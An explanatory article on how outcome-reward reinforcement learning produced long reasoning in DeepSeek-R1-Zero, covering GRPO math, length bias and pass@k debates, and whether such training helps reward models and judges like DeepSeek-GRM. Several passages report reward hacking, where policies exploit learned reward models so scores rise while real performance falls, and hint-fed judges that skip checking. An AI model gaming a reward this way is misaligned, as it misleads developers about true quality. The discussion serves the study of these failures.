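# Long Reasoning from Reinforcement Learning, and Whether It Carries Over to Reward Models

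## Reward models and reinforcement learning from outcomes

A reward model is a language model trained to score or rank the answers of other language models. Developers use its scores to train models on tasks where no simple test separates good answers from bad ones, and to pick the best of several answers after a model is deployed. A newer form of training uses no reward model. The language model being trained attempts problems with known answers, and a program rewards it when its final answer is right, regardless of the steps before it. Models trained this way began to write long reasoning traces without being shown how. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, and "long" here means roughly a thousand tokens or more (a token is a word or part of a word).

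A judge's verdict, meaning its final score or choice, can be right or wrong, like an answer. If rewarding correct answers teaches a model to reason at length, rewarding correct verdicts might teach a judge to do the same, and might also make it better at judging. In early tests, long reasoning helped judges mainly on mathematics and code, and little on open-ended conversation or safety.

### Where rules can check an answer

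In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output, receives a numerical reward for it, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used rules to compute these rewards where possible. For mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For competition code, a compiler ran the policy's program against test cases.

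Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) define the outcome reward formally in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the complete output and *H* the position of its last token. The reward is zero at every token before *H* and equals *R*(*x*, *y*) at *H*, so the policy maximises the expected value of *R*(*x*, *y*). This reward does not grade the steps, so a trace full of errors that happens to reach the right answer receives the same reward as a correct derivation.

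Most requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no correct answer that a program can check against, so a reward model has to stand in for human preferences. DeepSeek used such models sparingly. For reasoning tasks it avoided learned reward models, because in large-scale training the policy finds and exploits their flaws (reward hacking), and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. For general requests it trained two. One learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared, and the other learned safety from 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. Even then, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. A reward model that was harder to exploit would extend reinforcement learning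 to a much wider range of tasks, which is the practical reason for wanting reward models that reason.

### Scores, critiques and verdicts

The traditional design is the scalar reward model, which outputs a number and no text. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. Developers copy a language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single number *r*(*x*, *y*), and train it on preference labels, which record which of two answers a person or a model preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

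$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training raises this probability for the preferred answer in each labelled pair. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how small that difference can be. Two answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat are identical except for one word. Answer A correctly states that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, while answer B incorrectly says "entanglement". A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters scored A at 4.48 and B at 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives a 50.2% probability that A is better, barely above chance. A third answer repeated B's error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66, the highest of the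 three, apparently because it was longer. The model outputs only a score, with no explanation for a developer to inspect.

Other reward models write text before the number or instead of it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepSeek's judge DeepSeek-GRM, classifies reward models by what they output and how they score. A semi-scalar model outputs a critique, the part of a judgement that applies criteria to an answer, and a separate number. A generative model writes only text, and a program extracts the score or choice from it. Scalar, semi-scalar and generative models can each work pointwise, giving each answer its own score, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. The table shows outputs for answers A and B under all six combinations. Only the scores 4.48 and 4.47 are measured; the other outputs are invented for illustration.

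| Kind of model | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A: 4.48, B: 4.47 | One number for the pair, say +0.3; a plus sign means A |
| Semi-scalar | A critique notes that "both alive and dead" describes superposition; a numerical layer then gives A 5.1 and B 2.0 | A critique compares the answers; the model's probability of naming A, say 0.9, serves as the score |
| Generative | The critique ends with "A: 9, B: 3" | The critique ends with "A is better" |

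A pairwise model cannot rate a single answer, needs an extra procedure to handle more than two, and may change its verdict when the answers swap places. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta on training judges, addresses this position bias partly by training a pointwise judge that reads one answer at a time. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas a generative model can write a different judgement each time, so a developer can combine several verdicts by voting. But producing text takes far longer than computing one number, and Liu, Wang and colleagues count the delay as an obstacle to using generative models in large training runs.

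The question of long reasoning applies to models that judge answers as well as to models that write them. Any language model can act as a judge when asked to evaluate an answer, even if it wasn't trained to.

### How GRPO turns outcomes into training

Most experiments on reasoning judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a value model alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces an output to the extent that its reward exceeds the prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up memory and computing power. It is also hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token, because it must make a prediction at every token.

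GRPO removes the value model. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction. For a question *q*, the policy samples *G* outputs *o*₁ to *o*_G, which earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The advantage of output *i* is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

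With an outcome reward, every token in the output receives this same advantage. Each token *t* of output *i* then contributes the quantity

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the policy, with parameters θ, maximises the expected value of this quantity, averaged first over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs in the group:

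$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{mean}_i\ \mathrm{mean}_t\ L_{i,t}\,\big]$$

Here ρ is the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The update makes the tokens of above-average outputs more likely and those of below-average outputs less likely. Clipping removes any incentive to push ρ far beyond the range set by ε in a single round. The last term of *L* penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. *D*_KL measures the distance between the two, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised.

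These settings vary a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a β of 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 and a β of 0.001. For a judge, Liu, Wang and colleagues used groups of four, to save computation, and a β of 0.08.

Suppose a group has four outputs, one correct with a reward of 1 and three wrong with a reward of −1 each. The mean reward is −0.5. The correct output is 1.5 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.5 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4) ≈ 0.87. The correct output therefore has an advantage of 1.5/0.87 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong output has an advantage of −0.5/0.87 ≈ −0.58. On a hard question like this one, the advantage of the single success is three times as large in magnitude as that of each failure. On an easy question, with three outputs correct and one wrong, the signs reverse, so the wrong output has an advantage of −1.73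 and each correct one has 0.58.

When all four outputs earn the same reward, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and at least one incorrect output.

### From correct answers to correct verdicts

These formulas can also be used outside mathematics, for example to train a judge. The question *q* becomes a question plus the answers to be judged, the policy writes judgements, and a judgement is rewarded when its verdict matches the preference label. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the judge's highest score falls on the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. The worked group can be read as four judgements of the answers about Schrödinger's cat, one favouring A and three favouring B. The judgement for A gets an advantage of 1.73, and GRPO makes all of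 its text more likely, including whatever reasoning came before the verdict.

Whitehouse and colleagues use rewards of 1 for correct verdicts and 0 for incorrect ones, and describe their method as analogous to that of DeepSeek-R1. The different scale does not change the advantages. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, and again yield advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Their training pairs do not depend on human labels either. For a mathematical problem, the worse answer is one that does not match the known solution. For an ordinary user request, a model writes a distorted version of the request and answers that instead, and this answer is presumed to be the worse one.

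The same algorithm works unchanged for reward models, but the training signal is weaker. A guess at a math problem is rarely right, because there are usually many possible answers. A pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a judge that guesses is rewarded half the time, and GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that preceded a lucky guess just as it would sound reasoning. The label may also reflect taste or error, whereas the solution to an equation is a matter of fact.

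### Principles and rubrics

A reasoning judge can check an equation by solving it again, but to judge a letter of condolence it must first decide what makes one good. Much of the work on reasoning judges consists of stating such criteria explicitly. A principle is one criterion, stated in words, for judging an answer. The practice of giving principles to language models goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), for which researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote about ten principles. A model used a principle to choose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replaced human labels for harm in training the reward model.

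A rubric is a list of principles for one question, often with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) traces the term to educational measurement and distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic assessment would give an answer about Schrödinger's cat one overall grade. An analytic rubric would grade its accuracy and clarity separately. An atomic rubric would ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer names superposition. The atomic rubric would separate A from B immediately, but only if its writer knew to ask about superposition.

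Rubrics can also supply the reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines a reward from several weighted criteria, and points out that a checkable answer is the special case with a single criterion of weight 1, which is whether the output matches the known solution. On this view, mathematics and letter-writing differ in degree. A practical gap remains, because a program can check whether two numbers match, but it takes a judge to decide whether a letter is tactful.

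### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on reasoning judges comes from four benchmarks published in 2024. Their basic item is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better, and a judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it prefers the answer labelled better. Guessing gives 50% on pairs, so a judge that scores 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 such items in four categories. Chat contains open-ended requests with fairly clear winners. Chat Hard adds trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different instruction. Safety tests whether a judge prefers refusals when requests are dangerous and real answers when requests are harmless but sound alarming, such as "how to kill an enemy in a video game". Reasoning, which makes up nearly half of the items, pairs correct mathematics and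 code with faulty versions. Comparing scores by category, rather than only the overall average, can show where long reasoning helps.

RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style. It covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and mostly draws both answers from the same model so the judge cannot simply favour the stronger model's work. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. In the 2024 tests, the best scalar model averaged 70.1% overall, but leading models scored only 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer, which is worse than random guessing.

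*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios, with prompts from real users and more than 18,000 pairs. The labels are based on scores from GPT-4, and human annotators agreed with them on roughly three quarters of a sample. RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which a judge passes only if it ranks the winning answer above every losing answer on a list. Each list has at least two losing answers, so a random ranking passes at most a third of the time, compared with half the time on pairs. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on helpfulness pairs and 63.9% on the corresponding lists.

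*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which comes closest to separating checkable tasks from uncheckable ones. Its preference part holds 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Its correctness part pairs right and wrong answers by the same model to questions from five established tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. If reasoning helps a judge only where answers are checkable, the judge should improve on the correctness part but not on the preference part.

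High accuracy on such pairs does not guarantee a useful reward model. Frick and colleagues trained policies with different reward models and had Chatbot Arena's users judge them. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to RewardBench, reports that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the new benchmark produced similarly good policies.

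## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: long reasoning from rewards for correct answers

The best-documented case of long reasoning arising from outcome rewards is a single training run, which produced the experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and gave it no example traces to imitate. In January 2025, DeepSeek released it alongside DeepSeek-R1, a version for general use that was trained in several stages, some of which used example traces.

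### The training run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. A base model has only learned to continue text, and this one was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected that human-written examples would narrow what the model tried. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that the solutions people write down often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

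Each question came in a short template describing an assistant that first thinks through the reasoning process and then gives its answer, with tags around each part. The template contained no instructions to check the work or use a particular method. Outputs earned an accuracy reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted format reward for keeping the reasoning inside its tags. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled outputs each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. It took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour and excluding the cost of the base model.

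The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students in which every answer is a number. At the start of training, 15.6% of the model's sampled answers were right. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reports that this rose to 71.0% by the end of training. The revised version reports 77.9%, as does the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). All three versions report 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems, with majority voting, which takes the most common of several sampled answers.

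Accuracy improved most on harder problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

Over the same period, the traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek capped outputs at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the cap. Both accuracy and length jumped at that point, which may explain why later versions of the paper report a higher AIME score than the first.

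The content of the traces changed too. In one example, an intermediate version of the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x and had squared both sides twice when it broke off, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek measured such behaviour by counting reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", from a list drawn up by three people. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The traces were also getting longer, and longer text contains more of most words, which makes the overall rise weaker evidence of a change in content, but the late increase in "wait" is harder to explain by length alone.

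### How a reward on the last line changes the lines before it

The reward has no term for output length or for checking work. Both can still increase because GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so whatever tends to precede a correct answer becomes more likely.

An invented group of 16 outputs shows the process. Suppose that in four of them the policy happens to write a sentence such as "let me check this by substitution", and that three of these four catch a slip and end with the right answer. Of the twelve outputs without a check, three are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is 6/16 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct output has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The average advantage of the outputs with a check is

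$$\frac{3 \times 1.29 - 1 \times 0.77}{4} \approx 0.77$$

and the average for those without a check is

$$\frac{3 \times 1.29 - 9 \times 0.77}{12} \approx -0.26$$

The update therefore makes the checking sentence more likely, although the reward program only ever looked at the final number.

The same arithmetic makes traces longer. At the point where a trace could end, the policy either begins its final answer or keeps writing, and the update from this group made it more likely to keep writing. When the policy next samples 16 answers to a similar question, more than four will probably contain a check, and a few may contain two. If a second check also helps, the next update will make it more likely too. Over thousands of such updates, short solutions can grow into traces of several thousand tokens.

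The method assigns credit crudely. A pointless remark in a correct output receives the same advantage, 1.29, as the step that solved the problem, and a sound step in a wrong output receives −0.77. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the whole reward arriving at the final token. Over many groups, the advantages given to pointless remarks mostly cancel out, because such remarks appear in right and wrong outputs alike and the advantages in each group add up to zero. This takes many samples, which is one reason the method needs so much computing power.

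On this account, outputs should grow longer only where the extra length makes a correct answer more likely. If the policy already solves a question directly, outputs with a check are right no more often than outputs without one, so checking has no advantage. The jump at step 8,200 is also consistent with this account. An output that reaches the length cap before giving an answer cannot earn the accuracy reward, so a low cap penalises the longest traces, even those that might have reached a correct answer.

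The choice of algorithm may also have mattered. PPO, as usually applied to language models, subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting from the reference model. These penalties add up, so a long output loses more reward than a short one. GRPO puts the penalty in its objective instead of the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's penalty may implicitly discourage length and keep traces from growing. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move far from its starting point over the whole run.

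### What the base model could already do

In the invented group, four outputs contained a check before any training had encouraged one. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what the policy sometimes writes, so it matters how much reflection DeepSeek-V3-Base produced before reinforcement learning began. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran the base model on 500 MATH questions and used both keywords and a language model to detect self-reflection in its answers. They found a fair number of examples. One answer, about Pascal's triangle, included the words "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

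The habit probably came from the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek states that it did not add such text on purpose. "No example traces" therefore applies only to the reinforcement learning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared the base model with the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same questions. Training made the model reflect more often, but answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than answers without it. A trace full of "wait" and "let me verify" is therefore poor evidence of good reasoning. The finding is still consistent with the explanation in terms of advantages, because a model may reflect most on the questions it finds hardest, which would lower the accuracy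 of answers with reflection even if every check helped.

Attempts to repeat the experiment on smaller models need even more careful interpretation. Most of them started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% when the question was in DeepSeek's template. A training run that starts from the template can therefore show a large gain while mostly recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. They also found that a smaller Qwen model trained only on grade-school arithmetic problems nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder problems. The arithmetic problems could hardly have taught it competition mathematics, so they conclude that training reinforced sound habits the model already had.

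DeepSeek's position is closer to this view than the phrase "aha moment" suggests. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that reinforcement learning unlocks it. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since both hold that the base model supplies the raw behaviour and the reward makes it frequent.

### The length bias in GRPO

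A second rival explanation is that the training algorithm, GRPO, would lengthen traces even if length did not help. GRPO averages over the tokens of each output, so it divides each output's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this division favours long wrong answers.

Take two wrong answers to the same question, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Both have the same reward, so both have the same advantage, say the −0.58 that a wrong answer receives in a group with one success and three failures. After the division, the penalty on each token is

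$$\frac{-0.58}{100} = -0.0058 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-0.58}{1000} = -0.00058$$

Each token of the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one does. The update therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the update favours shorter ones. With an advantage of 1.73, each token of a 100-token correct answer gains 0.0173, while each token of a 1,000-token one gains only 0.00173. The net effect should therefore depend on how often the policy is right, with answers getting longer on hard questions and shorter on easy ones.

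Two experiments agree with this prediction. *RL in Name Only* (2025) tested a simpler training method and found that learning from both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than learning from correct answers alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. The second result is weaker evidence, because difficult questions would produce both longer attempts and more errors under any algorithm.

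The most direct test is to remove the division by output length, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did in their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO. They also removed the division by the standard deviation in the advantage, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outputs grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms, but they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off only under ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks without hurting accuracy.

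This result shows that part of the growth in length accompanies improvement and remains after the correction, as the explanation based on useful checks predicts. The rest is padding in failed attempts, caused by the objective. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the division by length, although only that division treats long and short outputs to the same question differently.

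It is uncertain how much the bias contributed to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step. In the group of four, one success at 1.73 offsets three failures at −0.58. The same paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a later variant of GRPO that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides by output length, but the one printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each output as a whole and does not divide by its length. If DeepSeek trained with the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1*, this bias would not have affected the run.

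Switching to PPO does not necessarily avoid the problem. The PPO objective does not divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations and found that all five do. Some of the replications that reported long reasoning under PPO used this code. Longer responses over the course of training are therefore weak evidence of improved reasoning unless accuracy also rises, and the same is true for judges trained with these algorithms.

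### New ability, or ability that is easier to sample

If training mainly selects among things the base model can already write, it might make correct answers more frequent without bringing any new problem within reach. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*. The model attempts each problem *k* times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@*k* with a large *k* approximates the set of problems that the model can solve at all. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

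$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Average pass@1 can rise while pass@128 falls, as in this invented example with two problems. The base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so average pass@1 climbs from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages only 50% because it never solves the second problem.

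Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics, code and visual reasoning, models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when *k* was small. The base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. Other trained models began nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME but eventually lost their lead. Longer training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256.

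A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so the authors read the traces behind correct answers to the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six, though these samples are tiny. The pattern also appeared in code, which is a cleaner test because a guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

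Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' traces were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already produce them. By contrast, distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's traces, solved problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts.

This limit may not apply to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is far larger than the models of 7 to 32 billion parameters used in the mathematics experiments. The authors also suggest that further scaling of reinforcement learning might overcome the limit. Whether training adds an ability also depends on what counts as one. A correct solution that appears once in several hundred attempts is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it, and majority voting will never select it. Raising its frequency to 90% makes a practical difference, even if the base model could already produce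 it.

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the model can solve, supplies guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new patterns. Since the new material comes from the teacher, the result is compatible with the finding that distillation widens a model's range. It shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend what the base model can solve, but not that a reward for correct answers does so by itself.

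Pass@*k* is little help in determining whether training has taught a judge something new. A judge that picks between two answers at random has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, so nearly every judge appears able to reach nearly every correct verdict. Only reading the judgements themselves could show whether the judge had learned something new.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used learned reward models only briefly

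DeepSeek-R1-Zero was awkward to use. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and training on problems with checkable answers had done little for its writing or general conversation. DeepSeek-R1 was meant to fix this, and its training had four stages:

1. Warm-up fine-tuning on thousands of example traces. DeepSeek sampled these from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style.
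2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces with correct answers and the rest ordinary tasks such as writing and translation.
4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests together, with the two learned reward models for helpfulness and safety supplying the rewards for general requests.

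The table shows scores after each stage. Codeforces is a programming competition with a chess-style rating. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
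| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 2 is the closest to the DeepSeek-R1-Zero experiment. It raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score by fewer than six, and it lowered the Arena-Hard score by almost four. So reinforcement learning on checkable problems did little for open-ended requests, even for a model that writes answers. The large gains on open-ended requests came in stage 4, when training began to use the learned reward models.

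Those gains probably overstate the improvement that users would notice, because the training signal resembled the test. DeepSeek labelled the preference pairs for the helpfulness model by giving an earlier model the judging prompt from Arena-Hard. As precautions, however, it had each pair judged four times with the order of the answers randomised, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

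The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that a user would read, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it. So for general requests, too, training reinforced the reasoning only through its result. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the summary, because harmful content could appear in either.

DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400 steps because of reward hacking. When it used such a reward for longer, the helpfulness model's score kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) suggests that the stages also come in this order because reasoning skills are fragile at first, and preference rewards become feasible only after rule-based training and fine-tuning have made those skills solid.

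### The conditions under which long traces arose

Guo and colleagues name three requirements: hard questions, a reliable way to verify answers, and enough computing power. Hard questions matter because the reward reinforces long reasoning only if it makes a correct answer more likely. For reliable verification, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which it could not easily check, and used only mathematics problems whose answer was a number, an expression or an equation.

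The base model also has to be capable, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers and some checking of work to select from at the outset. DeepSeek got worse results from applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B than from fine-tuning the same model on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Liu, Chen and colleagues saw only a minimal gain from reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, until they trained it further on mathematical text.

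The training set-up also has to permit long outputs. DeepSeek allowed tens of thousands of tokens per output and used an algorithm that did not penalize each additional token.

Reliable verification is the hardest of these conditions to meet outside mathematics and code. For tasks such as writing, Guo and colleagues used human annotation to create training examples.

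## DeepSeek-GRM and DeepSeek-R1 compared as judges

In April 2025, three months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University used the same algorithm to train a judge, DeepSeek-GRM. They called the training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT). For each question, the judge writes its own principles, applies them in a critique, and scores each answer. The main version has 27 billion parameters and started from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google.

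DeepSeek-GRM writes fairly short judgements. DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason at length about mathematics and code but had no special training in judging. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested both on RewardBench. Their comparison is an early look at whether long reasoning learned on problems with checkable answers makes a model a better judge.

### How DeepSeek-GRM judges an answer

DeepSeek's model card for a 16-billion-parameter version includes the judge's instructions. They list four general criteria: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance, and describe what earns a high, middling or low score on each. The judge must add criteria that suit the question, give each criterion a weight, compare the answers step by step, and then score each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10.

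One of the card's examples is a request for an Excel formula. The user wants to find the value of cell CB5 in columns D and E and return the matching rows from columns Q to T, along with the last six entries up to a date stored in cell CK4. The judge receives three answers, of which the first is labelled the best. Its formula uses both CB5 and CK4. The second answer searches for the larger of two other cells instead of CB5. The third does not use the date and relies on JOIN, a function Excel does not have. A principle such as "the formula uses both cells that the user named" would rank the first answer highest. Final scores of 5, 3 and 2 (invented here for illustration) would match the label.

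But the first formula does not work either, because it puts a range of cells inside braces, where Excel accepts only constants. A judge that only checked whether each formula runs would reject all three. To agree with the label, a judge has to decide which formula comes closest to what the user wanted, and the principles are meant to guide that decision.

DeepSeek observed that the judge writes brief, fairly fixed principles for simple questions with two answers, and more detailed principles with longer critiques for complex questions or for four or more answers.

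### A pilot experiment on principles

Before training the judge, Liu, Wang and colleagues checked whether principles improve judgements. They tested the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-27B on Chat Hard, the RewardBench category with trick questions and superficially attractive answers. Gemma chose the better answer in 59.1% of pairs without principles, 64.0% when it first wrote its own principles, and 68.0% with a filtered set of principles.

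Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so each of these figures has a standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited number of items) of a little over 2 points. The full rise of almost nine points is unlikely to be due to chance, but either step alone is less certain. GPT-4o, a much stronger judge to begin with, gained almost nothing from writing its own principles.

The 68.0% needs careful reading because the researchers used the correct labels to filter the principles, keeping those that had led to the right verdict and discarding the rest. This filtering is impossible in real use, where nobody has the labels. It could also raise accuracy without finding generally better principles. If a principle's wording nudges the judge towards one answer more or less at random, keeping the wordings that nudged it the right way still raises the score. The experiment therefore shows that principles influence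 verdicts and that a judge could gain from choosing them well. It does not show whether a model can learn to choose them without seeing the label, which SPCT was an attempt to teach.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

SPCT has two stages. The first is a warm-up called rejective fine-tuning, named for how the researchers filtered the training examples. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each set of answers several times. The researchers kept a judgement only if the answer labelled best got the highest score. They also dropped questions that the model judged correctly every time, because those were too easy to teach the judge much.

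DeepSeek-V2.5 judged some questions wrongly on every attempt. To get examples for these too, Liu, Wang and colleagues also sampled judgements with a hint that named the best answer, and kept those whose scores agreed with the hint. They found that these judgements sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. A model given the verdict can praise the right solution without checking any of it, and a judge that imitates such examples may learn to do the same. The researchers took this as a reason for a second stage in which the judge gets no hints and learns from its own attempts.

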